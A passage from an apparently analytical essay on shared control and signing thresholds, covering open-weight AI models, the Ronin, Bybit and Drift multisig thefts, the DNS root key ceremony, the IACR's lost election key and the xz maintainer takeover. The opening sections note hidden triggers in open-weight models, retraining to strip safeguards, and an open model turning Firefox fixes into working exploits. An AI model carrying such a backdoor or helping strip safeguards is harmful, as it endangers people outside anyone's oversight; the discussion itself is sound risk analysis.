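This limits one advantage that supporters claim for open weights. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment, recommends open-weight models to hospitals partly because hospitals can audit the weights and run the models themselves. A hospital can test its own copy thoroughly and know that the copy won't change afterwards, but a clean test result does not rule out a hidden trigger. In the same study, the closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.5% higher than the open-weight GLM-5 but cost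 ten times as much to test, so a hospital that values independence may find the difference in quality acceptable.

People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company are in much the same position as Steem holders who left their coins on an exchange, because the host has the copy and can withdraw or alter it. Model users can still switch hosts if another offers the model. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute, lists results for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from both Moonshot's own service and a separate host, Fireworks.

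### What the user does not keep

Users must supply their own computing power. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. An organization that rents larger machines depends on a cloud provider, which a government can also pressure. Smaller models reduce this dependence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

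Training a successor is much harder than running a copy. Developers often withhold the training data and code, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, and training takes enormous computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, the minimum for joining Covenant's training run, would take roughly 25 years to do this at 40% of its rated speed. Hive's producers could keep developing their chain because they already ran servers like the ones they needed, whereas most users of an AI model could fine-tune it but could not afford to train its successor.

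They also lose the developer's support. If a researcher finds a way around the model's safeguards or a flaw in its answers, users have to find and install a fix themselves.

A copy of a model quickly becomes outdated if no one develops a successor. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A model that started four months behind and was never updated would be about 16 months behind after a year.

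The gap also depends on the test. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train their models on the questions. But the gap does not seem to be growing steadily. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026) found no tendency for closed models to extend their lead.

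Users can avoid falling further behind by switching to another developer's open-weight model, as long as others keep publishing them. The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's May comparison came from Chinese companies, which compete with one another but all answer to Beijing. If Beijing told them to stop publishing weights, users could lose several sources of new models at once. Users would keep their existing copies, as they would if Washington put similar pressure on American developers.

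### The objection that nobody can recall the weights

Developers cannot take published weights back. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta learned this in 2023, when it tried to remove copies of its Llama weights that were spreading online. A few months later, Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2. Websites that host models can delete them, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but deletion does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

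Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Steem's users could leave for Hive without endangering outsiders, whereas one person with a dangerous model may harm people who never chose to use it. Open weights therefore prevent a captured developer from controlling everyone's copy, but they also give each downloader complete control of one. This creates a 1-of-n rule for misuse, because any one of the n people who have the weights can misuse the model without the others' agreement.

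Some of these dangers already exist in practice. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. Anthropic could suspend access to Fable and add a filter, but GLM-5.3's developer cannot do either for copies on other people's machines.

Defenders of openness reply that keeping one model closed achieves little when other open models can do the same things. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model for practical biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but other open-weight models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). On that test, the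 release added little to what open-weight models could already do.

They also argue that open models limit the power of the companies that control closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites evidence that customers in one marketplace switch between open and closed models as prices and capabilities change. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* quotes a developer's estimate that an hour of coding help costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A company has less power over customers who can easily switch to a cheaper model.

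The reply is convincing for a model that adds little to what people can already download. It does not justify publishing the first model with a dangerous new ability, because no earlier release has made that ability available. Using the reply repeatedly can also be misleading, because each developer may correctly say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The total danger still grows, and nobody can undo any of the releases.

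A developer can reduce this risk by offering a model as a service for some months before publishing its weights. It would have time to see how people misuse the model, and could still decide not to publish. Users would get an older model to fall back on, but they would have no copy of the current one if they lost access before its weights came out.

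## Bybit, Ronin and Drift: thefts approved by several signers

Many projects put a multisig in charge of their money or software because its keys, unlike BonkDAO's votes, can't be bought on an exchange. Thieves have responded by targeting the keyholders and the tools they rely on. Between 2022 and 2026, they used only valid signatures to take about $2.4 billion from three systems that required several signatures.

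Before a multisig carries out an instruction, it checks that there are enough valid signatures. A successful check proves that somebody used the required number of keys to sign that exact instruction, but not that the keys were under separate control, that their holders understood the instruction, or that they still wanted it when it took effect.

The table compares the signatures each system required with what the thieves had to compromise to get them.

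| System | Signatures required | What the thieves compromised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company | $622 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Several | One supplier's website | $1.5 billion |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Two signers | $295 million |

### Ronin: five keys and one company

Ronin is the blockchain behind the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a service that held their deposits on Ethereum while they used matching tokens on Ronin. The bridge had nine computers, called validators, and any five of them could approve a withdrawal (Fortune, 2022).

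Sky Mavis, the company that makes Axie Infinity, ran four of the nine validators. It also had access to a fifth, which belonged to Axie DAO, an organization of the game's token holders. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that in November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and wanted to offer them free transactions, so the DAO let it sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

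Attackers later deceived one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to get into the company's systems, including its four validators. The forgotten permission gave them the fifth signature. On March 23, 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

The bridge required five keys, but the attackers needed to break into only one company, so it was no safer than a bridge with a single owner. The DAO's key was independent of Sky Mavis when the network was set up, but it lost that independence through a temporary favor unrelated to security. The list of validators did not show the change.

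Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it learned of the theft when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

In its *Community Alert* (2022), Ronin said on March 30 that all the evidence pointed to people being deceived, not to a technical flaw. The next day it blamed the small number of validators and set a goal of 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators would not have helped if the same company had run most of them. The more useful part of the plan was to divide the 21 among partners, community members and other stakeholders (Blockworks, *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*).

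Ronin also raised the threshold from five of nine validators to eight. The attackers would then also have needed three of the four validators that belonged to neither Sky Mavis nor the DAO. But Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network, and with a threshold of eight, two stuck validators are enough to stop every withdrawal. If each validator were independently out of action 10% of the time, withdrawals would be impossible about 23% of the time, compared with 0.09% under the old rule.

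### Bybit: several signers and one website

Bybit is one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. On February 21, 2025, its staff set out to move some ether from a cold wallet, which is kept off the internet for safety, to one easier to access. Several employees had to sign the transfer, and all of them used Safe{Wallet}, another company's website, to see and approve it.

According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, attackers had tricked one of Safe's developers earlier that month and taken over the developer's computer. They used it to reach the online storage that held the website's code, and replaced part of that code. The new code changed transactions during signing, but only those from Bybit's wallet or one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. The website worked as usual for Safe's other customers.

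Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer on their screens, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers about $1.5 billion in ether. According to the Wilson Center, altered code changed the transfer's destination. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* gives a more detailed account, in which the signers unknowingly replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the attackers' own. NCC Group, another security company, agrees that the signers handed over control of the wallet. If so, they authorized a capture and not just a bad payment, and the attackers no longer needed their signatures after that.

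The signers kept their keys on hardware wallets, small devices that can sign a transaction without revealing the key to the computer. This kept the keys safe, but the devices did not fully show what the transactions would do. Engineers call this blind signing, and it meant the signers had to rely on the website's description.

Bybit hired the security firm Sygnia to investigate. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported that Sygnia found the altered code on every computer involved in the signing. The attackers had put it in place two days before the theft and restored the original code two minutes after.

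So the attackers only needed to compromise one developer's computer, however many signatures Bybit required. Twice as many signers would have seen the same false description. This was an unusually complete common-cause failure, because the theft could have succeeded even if all the signers had read the screen closely and discussed the transfer with one another before signing.

### The dispute over blame

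Bybit and Safe both stressed what the attackers had not compromised. Bybit (2025) said that its own infrastructure was sound and that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to deceive Bybit's signers. The Safe team agreed that the attack came through a developer's computer, and added that outside researchers had found no weakness in Safe's source code or in the programs that run its wallets on the blockchain (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025).

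Both statements can be true. Safe's source code may have been faultless, but the signers' browsers loaded something else. Nobody seems to have broken into Bybit's computers, but those computers ran the attackers' code because Bybit trusted the website that supplied it. Trail of Bits describes the signers' devices as compromised, which conflicts with Sygnia's finding only if loading a hostile web page counts as a compromise.

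Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of the exchange Binance, criticized Safe's explanation as vague. He asked how one developer's machine could have affected an account that Bybit operated, and how the attackers had got past the check on several signers' hardware devices. On March 6 Safe traced the breach to one developer's laptop, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. That partly answers Zhao's questions, but the one about the hardware devices is for Bybit to answer. Trail of Bits thinks the signers probably had no second way to check a transaction, though it warns that it was working from outside and may be wrong about Bybit's practices.

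The Wilson Center concludes that extra precautions by either company would have made the theft less likely, which seems right. Safe failed to protect its website. Bybit let its staff rely solely on one supplier's website to see what they were signing, for a wallet that held $1.5 billion. Trail of Bits sees similar failures behind thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital in the preceding year.

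Bybit remained the largest cryptocurrency theft until October 2026, when Binance lost about $6.3 billion (Randall, 2026, *Binance hack*). The attackers didn't steal Binance's keys either. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, found that the exchange's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. Exchanges pay customers around the clock from wallets that need no human approval, so there were no human signers to deceive. The attackers got in through the engineers who maintained the wallet software. They reached the engineers' devices partly through a tampered download and a fake recruitment process, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

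### Drift: approvals signed in advance

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, held over $400 million in deposits (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). A Security Council of five people controlled its most important settings. Any two of them could act, and their decisions took effect at once.

The attackers spent about six months getting to know people at Drift. According to Drift's investigation, reported by The Hacker News (2026), they posed as a trading firm and met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, starting in fall 2025. They had convincing careers and professional contacts, asked informed questions, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift concluded that the people who came to the meetings were working for North Korea, though they were not North Koreans. The attackers may have infected two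 contributors' computers, one through a shared code project and the other through a wallet app that the contributor agreed to test.

By March 23, 2026, two council members had signed approvals that the attackers could use later. A Solana transaction normally expires if it isn't submitted within about 90 seconds of signing, but these used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. On April 1 the attackers submitted two such transactions and became Drift's administrators. They then removed the withdrawal limits, got the platform to accept a worthless token as security for loans, and borrowed the platform's real assets against that token. This took about 12 minutes, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). Drift paused the platform nearly two and a half hours after the takeover.

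It remains unclear exactly how the attackers got the approvals. BlockSec found that nobody had stolen the signers' keys and concluded that the attackers had misled the signers. In its first statement, quoted in The Record's *Drift crypto platform confirms $280 million stolen in hack*, Drift blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals." A misrepresented approval comes from a signer who thought they were agreeing to something else, as at Bybit, while an unauthorized one could come from malicious software using a signer's computer without their knowledge. A clearer description of the transaction would help prevent misrepresented approvals, but not necessarily unauthorized ones.

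Accounts also differ on whether the council had recently become weaker. On March 27 Drift moved the council's powers to a new multisig because a member had changed. This made useless the approvals the attackers had already collected, but they had replaced them by March 30. Rekt's *Drift Protocol* says the move lowered the threshold from three of five to two of five and replaced four of the five signers. BlockSec's account implies that two signatures were already enough before the move. Range, a company that sells security services to such projects, says the move also removed an existing delay, typically of 24 to 72 hours.

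If Rekt is right about the threshold, and each signer independently had a 10% chance of being deceived, the change raised the chance of capture from 0.9% to 8.1%.

At Drift, unlike at Ronin and Bybit, the attackers had to win over as many signers as the rule required, but Drift had set that number low. If the signers were the contributors whom the false trading firm had befriended, they were also less independent than two strangers would have been. Colleagues who have met the same pleasant visitors at the same conferences tend to all trust them, and one person's trust gives the next a reason to be less careful.

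The attackers' identity is not fully settled. Drift first attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to the North Korean group UNC4736. Drift (2026) later reported that the security firm Mandiant had conclusively attributed it to another North Korean group, UNC6862. Investigators have therefore linked North Korea to all three thefts. A state that can pay people to spend six months on one target is more likely than an ordinary thief to succeed against each signer, so a threshold that is adequate against thieves may be too low against a government.

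### Who paid for the losses

Victims' chances of getting their money back depended mostly on whether a company could afford to repay them. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors, led by Binance, and used it along with its own funds to guarantee users' deposits. Bybit borrowed to cover its shortfall and told customers they would lose nothing.

Drift had fewer resources to cover its losses, which it put at $295.7 million, up from the $280 million it first announced. Tether, which issues a digital dollar, and other partners proposed to contribute up to $147.5 million over time, much of it in loans and credit tied to the platform's revenue. *Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash* (Stone, 2026) reported that in October 2026 victims were getting about one cent on the dollar, while the attackers were still moving the stolen money through a service that hides where it goes.

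### Checking the transaction somewhere else

After Bybit, Trail of Bits recommended that signers check each transaction on a separate computer. A small program on that computer calculates a code that identifies the transaction, and the signer compares it character by character with the code on the hardware wallet. If the website showed false details, the codes will not match. Drift adopted a similar rule for its relaunch and also required signers to use a device reserved for signing.

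This makes the attacker compromise two things instead of one. But if the signers all run the same checking program, they share a second tool, and its author becomes a target. The check is also tedious, so people who have compared hundreds of matching codes may stop reading them carefully, and the attackers need only one such lapse.

Safe promised to lead an effort across the industry to make transactions easier to verify. The Wilson Center suggests simulating a transaction before signing it, so employees can preview where the money will go. Either measure would help only if the preview came from somewhere the attackers did not control, since a website that can display a false transaction can also display a false simulation. Automatic monitoring has a similar weakness. In an article on the Bybit theft, the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* quotes an expert who notes that if attackers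 gain privileged access through deception, their transactions may look normal to software trained to spot unusual ones.

Payments are also relatively easy to describe, since a device can show the amount and recipient on a small screen. No screen could show a signer what an update to an AI model's weights would do, because nobody can read that from the numbers. Signers could check that the update was the same file a trusted laboratory had tested, but they would then depend on the laboratory as Bybit's signers depended on Safe.

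Trail of Bits also suggests limiting what a signature can authorize. Bybit could have configured its wallet so that no ordinary approval could replace the program controlling it, or so that money could go only to addresses on a fixed list. The attackers would still have deceived the signers, but they would have gained much less. These limits make a wallet less flexible. Its owners will sometimes have a good reason to change the program or the list, and the procedure for doing so needs protection too.

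### Expiry dates and delays

Approvals that never expire let an attacker collect signers' mistakes over time. Suppose each of five people has a 1% chance in any week of approving a disguised request, and an attacker needs two approvals. The attacker's chance of success over half a year is about 32% if approvals never expire, but about 2.5% if they lapse at the end of each week, because both mistakes must then happen in the same week.

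Drift has removed the durable-nonce feature from its system. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana's developers have proposed removing it from the whole blockchain, with deactivation planned for 2027. Exchanges and custodians would then have to rethink how they sign offline. A firm that keeps its keys on a disconnected computer may need more than 90 seconds to carry a transaction there, collect several signatures and bring it back. Removing the feature could lead some firms to keep their keys online, where they are easier to steal. Approvals that lasted a day, or that a signer could easily withdraw, might largely avoid both problems.

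A delay between approval and execution would probably have protected Drift more than any other measure. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, recommends a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours for major actions. During that time, the council could have seen a pending transfer of administrative control to an unknown address, and would have known that it had not intended one. After the theft, the attackers sent bitcoin and ether worth roughly $5 million through a bridge called Wormhole, whose safety rules delayed both transfers until late July.

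A delay would have been less likely to save Ronin or Bybit. Ronin's owners took six days to notice that $622 million had gone, so they might not have noticed a pending withdrawal within three days. At Bybit, staff who reviewed the transfer on Safe's website would have seen the same false description as the signers. But the attackers would have had to leave their altered code in place longer, giving Safe or a careful customer more time to find it.

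Delays also slow down honest people in an emergency, when they may need to change a setting within minutes. One answer is to delay only the changes that give away power or money, and to let a single signer pause the system immediately. Attackers can also switch a delay off, as they did at Term Finance. If Range's account of Drift is correct, an ordinary reorganization had removed the council's delay five days before the theft, so the attackers didn't need to switch it off.

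### Signers from different organizations

Crowell & Moring advises companies to require a majority, such as three of five or four of seven, for the most important approvals. That rule would have made Drift harder to capture, but it would not have helped Bybit and would have done little for Ronin, which already required a majority. In those two thefts, what the signers had in common mattered more than how many had to sign.

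In response to the theft, Drift plans a new multisig whose signers will include established figures from Solana's core infrastructure, security and other financial projects, as well as some of its own contributors. An attacker who breaks into one company would then get only that company's keys. A fake trading firm would also find it harder to befriend enough of the signers, because they would not all go to the same meetings.

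But outsiders know less about the platform's daily business. A Drift employee might wonder why the council was transferring its powers on an ordinary Wednesday, while an outsider who signs for several projects may accept the explanation that comes with the request. If that explanation always comes from Drift's staff, an attacker who deceives or impersonates one employee can mislead every outside signer. Outsiders may also use the same signing website as the other signers.

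Drift will also disclose the signers' identities only to people who need to know them. This makes the signers harder to find and befriend, which is a sensible precaution after attackers spent six months befriending their targets. But it also prevents depositors from checking for themselves who employs the signers, or whether one company has come to control several of the keys, as Sky Mavis did at Ronin. An outside auditor could check this for them, but would have to check again whenever a signer changed jobs or lent someone else access.

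## The internet's root key and a lost election key

Drift plans to recruit outside signers and keep their names private. The organization that signs the top of the internet's naming system has used outside signers since 2010 and publishes their names. No theft or misuse of its key has come to light. In 2025 an association of cryptographers split an election key among three people, and its rightful holders could no longer use it.

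### What the root key protects

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. When somebody looks up example.org, a computer called a resolver queries the root for the location of the .org records, then queries .org about example.org. Originally, the resolver had no way to distinguish a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, a later set of extensions, adds digital signatures. Each level's signatures authenticate the keys of the level below, and every resolver that checks signatures stores the root's public key in advance.

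Anyone who captured the root's private key could make false records pass this check. If they could also get those records to a resolver, they could send its users to an impostor's computer. The key doesn't encrypt anything, and nobody can use it to switch off the internet.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) explains that two organizations share the work of signing the root. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps the root key and runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). It is an affiliate of ICANN, a California nonprofit that coordinates domain names. Verisign, an American company, signs the root's records with a separate key. About every three months, PTI uses the root key to sign the keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter. PTI can therefore keep the more important key offline and locked away almost all the time.

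### Seven people in a locked room

PTI keeps the root key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign without revealing the key. It has complete sets of equipment in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, so one site can take over if the other fails. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) places the August 2026 signing ceremony in El Segundo.

Using the key takes at least seven people. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers give access to the modules and to the credentials that activate them. Those credentials are kept in deposit boxes, and three of the site's seven Crypto Officers must bring the physical keys to their boxes. The officers come from different countries, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign from the role.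 The other four people work for ICANN or PTI.

PTI publishes the script and a video recording of each ceremony. The officers are also witnesses, and *Trusted Community Representative Roles* describes them as giving feedback during the ceremony and reporting on it to the wider internet community afterwards. Bybit's signers each trusted what a website showed them, whereas anyone trying to insert a false instruction into a root ceremony would have to do it in front of people following a public script. Those people still depend on the same software and modules, so the common-cause risk is smaller but remains.

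IANA states that these rules keep the chance of finding a dishonest group large enough to misuse the key below one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The binomial formula supports this, assuming one administrator, one witness and two controllers for each of the two controller roles:

- The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%.
- The chance that both controller roles include a dishonest person is (1 − 0.95²)², or 0.95%.
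- The chance that the administrator and the witness are both dishonest is 0.05², or 0.25%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 9 in 100 million. That assumes they are independent, but four of the seven people answer to ICANN or its affiliate. If an attacker could direct ICANN's staff, only the officers could stop the attack, and the chance would rise to 0.38%, about 42,000 times as high. Each site has its own seven officers, so if the attacker could also choose between the sites, the chance would be about 0.75%.

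### What still depends on ICANN

The officers are the most independent part of the arrangement. They have different employers and live under different governments, so an attacker would have to win over three of them separately. No single officer can block a ceremony, because five of a site's seven officers would have to stay away to prevent one there.

The officers' power is narrow, however. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives writes the rules and can change them immediately if it decides security requires it. PTI also keeps the list of officers, maintains the software and controls the buildings. The officers take home only the keys to their boxes, while the credentials stay in PTI's safe.

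The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much the officers' role depends on the organization they are supposed to check. For a time they could attend only remotely, as ICANN recalled in July 2026, so people inside the building had to handle their credentials for them. PTI also held fewer ceremonies, signing three quarters' worth of Verisign's keys at once in April 2020 and again in February 2021, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. IANA's rules allow this in an emergency, provided PTI controls the extra signatures until Verisign needs them. This kept the system running, but the officers had to consent to nine months of signatures at a time instead of three.

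The ceremony also doesn't cover changes to the root's contents. When the operator of .org wants to change its entry, PTI checks the request, and Verisign makes the change and signs it with its own key. No outside officer takes part. An attacker who wanted to alter one entry might do better to deceive PTI about the request or break into Verisign than to attack the ceremony. But IANA forbids anyone with a role in protecting the root key from also having a role in protecting Verisign's.

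ICANN, PTI, Verisign and both sites are in the United States, so the US government could pressure them all, as it pressured Anthropic. Foreign officers could refuse to attend a ceremony they thought improper and could publicize it, but they could not stop American authorities from seizing the equipment. The operators of resolvers are the last resort, because they decide which root key their resolvers accept. They could abandon a captured key, much as Steem's users abandoned a captured chain, if they could agree on a replacement.

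### The key change of October 2026

PTI replaced the root key for the second time on October 11, 2026. The first replacement was in October 2018. IANA estimates in its policy that a key will be in use for five years, and the old key was in use for eight. Replacing the key protects against stolen copies, but every resolver needs to have the new key first.

PTI generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. The wait works like a timelock, because it gives the root's operators a month to notice and revoke a key they did not introduce. By July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key, according to ICANN.

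The change went ahead on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN declared it complete on October 15 while still assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures. One administrator reported that servers with older software could no longer look up signed names and that email had stopped. PTI plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

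All the officers and locks protect a single 2,048-bit RSA key. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public one could bypass these physical protections. In early 2026, ICANN asked for comments on changing the key's algorithm and received 12 submissions, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns, according to its *Public Comment Summary Report Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Domain Brief reports that ICANN will keep its plan unchanged, generating a key for a different algorithm, ECDSA, in 2027 and retiring RSA in 2029.

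### How much a clean record proves

IANA (2026) announced in June the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception. Such an audit tests whether staff followed the stated controls, but it cannot establish that those controls would stop a government willing to spend years trying to get around them.

Sixteen years without a known theft is also weak evidence. If attackers had a 17% chance of stealing the key each year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of 16 years without a theft (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that somebody tried every year and that somebody else would have noticed a success. Attempts may have been rare, because there are easier ways to redirect a bank's customers, such as taking over the account the bank uses to manage its domain name. A thief with the root key might also use it against only a few people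 and never attract attention.

The record is much better evidence that PTI can keep a shared key usable. PTI has held more than 60 ceremonies, and a failure to produce signatures in time would have been hard to hide.

### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) organizes several of the main conferences on cryptography. In fall 2025 its members voted online for a month to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. They used Helios, a system that encrypts the ballots so nobody can read them during the vote.

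The IACR appointed three trustees, each with their own part of the key. According to its notice to members, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), all three were needed to decrypt the result, so that no two could work together to learn how people had voted. One trustee irretrievably lost his part. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the result.

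The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned, and Michel Abdalla took his place. The IACR opened a new vote on November 21, to run until December 20 with the same electoral roll, NDTV reported. This time, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. The association also promised clearer written procedures for trustees, Turner reported for the news site DIGIT.

The old 3-of-3 rule prevented any two trustees from reading the votes on their own, as its designers intended. It also let any one trustee cancel the election by losing a key or pretending to. Nobody has suggested that Yung did so on purpose, but under this rule outsiders would struggle to tell an accident from sabotage.

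### A secret hidden in a line

The IACR could have let any two of the three people recover the key, rather than giving one person the whole key or requiring all three. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among any number of people so that a chosen number of them can recover it.

For a threshold of two, the method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line

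y = 7 + 3x

The secret is the line's height where x is 0. The dealer gives Ann the point (1, 10), Ben the point (2, 13) and Carla the point (3, 16), then destroys the original. If Ben loses his point, Ann and Carla can still recover the secret. The line rises by 6 over the two steps between their points, or 3 per step, so the secret, one step back from Ann's point, is 10 − 3 = 7.

Ann alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through her point could start at any number. A secret of 2 would fit a line that rises by 8 per step, and a secret of 9 would fit one that rises by 1. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret fit a single share equally well. Gupta and Mahdavifar call this all-or-nothing security in an abstract that IACR (2025) posted a few weeks before the failed count.

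For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of t needs a curve with t − 1 random numbers:

y = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₍t−1₎x^(t−1)

Whoever combines the shares sees the secret, so the holders have to trust the computer that does it. They also have to trust one another to submit the right numbers. If Carla submitted 18 instead of 16, she and Ann would calculate a secret of 6 and might not realize it was wrong. If Ben added his point, they would see that the three points did not lie on one line.

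### Theft or loss

The table compares several rules, again with an independent 10% chance of capture and 10% chance of loss for each share.

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of lock-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3-of-7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

The IACR's move to 2-of-3 made a lock-up about ten times less likely but capture 28 times more likely. Schneier (2025) reported the change in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and a reader asked in the comments whether two trustees could now collude, which they could. Another reader proposed 3-of-5, which would stop any two trustees from colluding and survive the loss of any two shares. That seems the better rule, if the association can find two more trustworthy, careful people.

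PTI uses both of the seven-person rules in the table. Three of seven officers are enough to use the root key, because ceremonies must happen on time and guards, locks and four staff members also protect the key from theft. Restoring the key from its encrypted backups takes five of seven other outsiders, the Recovery Key Share Holders. They keep their shares in their own locations around the world, without PTI's guards, and PTI should rarely need them.

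The right balance also depends on what the key does. If PTI lost the root key, it could make another. IANA plans to publish a replacement within 48 hours in that case, and Verisign would have enough signatures to continue for at least 33 days. Resolvers that nobody updated in that time would fail, but no information would be lost. Losing a decryption key is worse, because the data it unlocks is gone unless someone has another copy. The IACR could rerun its election, but a company that lost the shared key to its only copy of an AI model's weights might have to train the model again.

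If someone stole the root key, PTI could revoke it and limit further damage, but if two trustees read the IACR's ballots, no new key could make the votes secret again. The association therefore had a legitimate reason to choose a strict rule. Its mistake was to make no allowance for losing a key, which happens even to experts. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Ben Adida, who built Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys was the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers."

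PTI checks for losses before they add up. Once a year, each Recovery Key Share Holder must prove that they still have their share. If a share is missing, PTI can issue a new set as long as at least five remain.

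## xz and LiteLLM: open-source software taken over through its maintainers

Using the internet's root key takes seven people in a guarded building, but one person with a laptop can often publish a new version of an open-source program that runs on millions of computers.

Control of open-source software is less distributed than it looks. Anyone may read the code, copy it, suggest changes or fork the project, but only the project's maintainers can release the finished package that users install. Usually any maintainer can do this alone, so publishing follows a 1-of-n rule in which n is often one or two. The package contains whatever the person who released it put there, and few users read the code before they run it.

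### How Jia Tan became a maintainer of xz

The xz program compresses files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and it became widely used in Linux, the family of operating systems that runs most internet servers. Collin maintained xz without pay.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz, lost control of the project. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless corrections. In April 2022, a user called Jigar Kumar started complaining that Collin was too slow to accept them, although he had accepted four of them. Another user, Dennis Ens, joined in, and both pressed Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project." Three weeks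 later he described Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Many of the email addresses behind the complaints appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. This was close to a Sybil attack, but xz held no votes for false identities to win, so their only use was to persuade one tired maintainer that his users wanted a change.

Tan then gradually gained more control over the project. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the public code directly. As co-maintainer, Tan needed nobody's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). In March 2023, Tan published a release for the first time and arranged to receive the reports from Google's automatic bug-finding service. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to pages that Tan controlled. According to a University of Calgary course blog, Collin and Tan had made about 96% of all changes to the code,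 so few other people can have known it well.

The attacker had to win over only Collin. Adding a second maintainer should have made xz less vulnerable to one person's illness or exhaustion, but it also gave an attacker another way in, because either maintainer could publish alone.

### The slow logins

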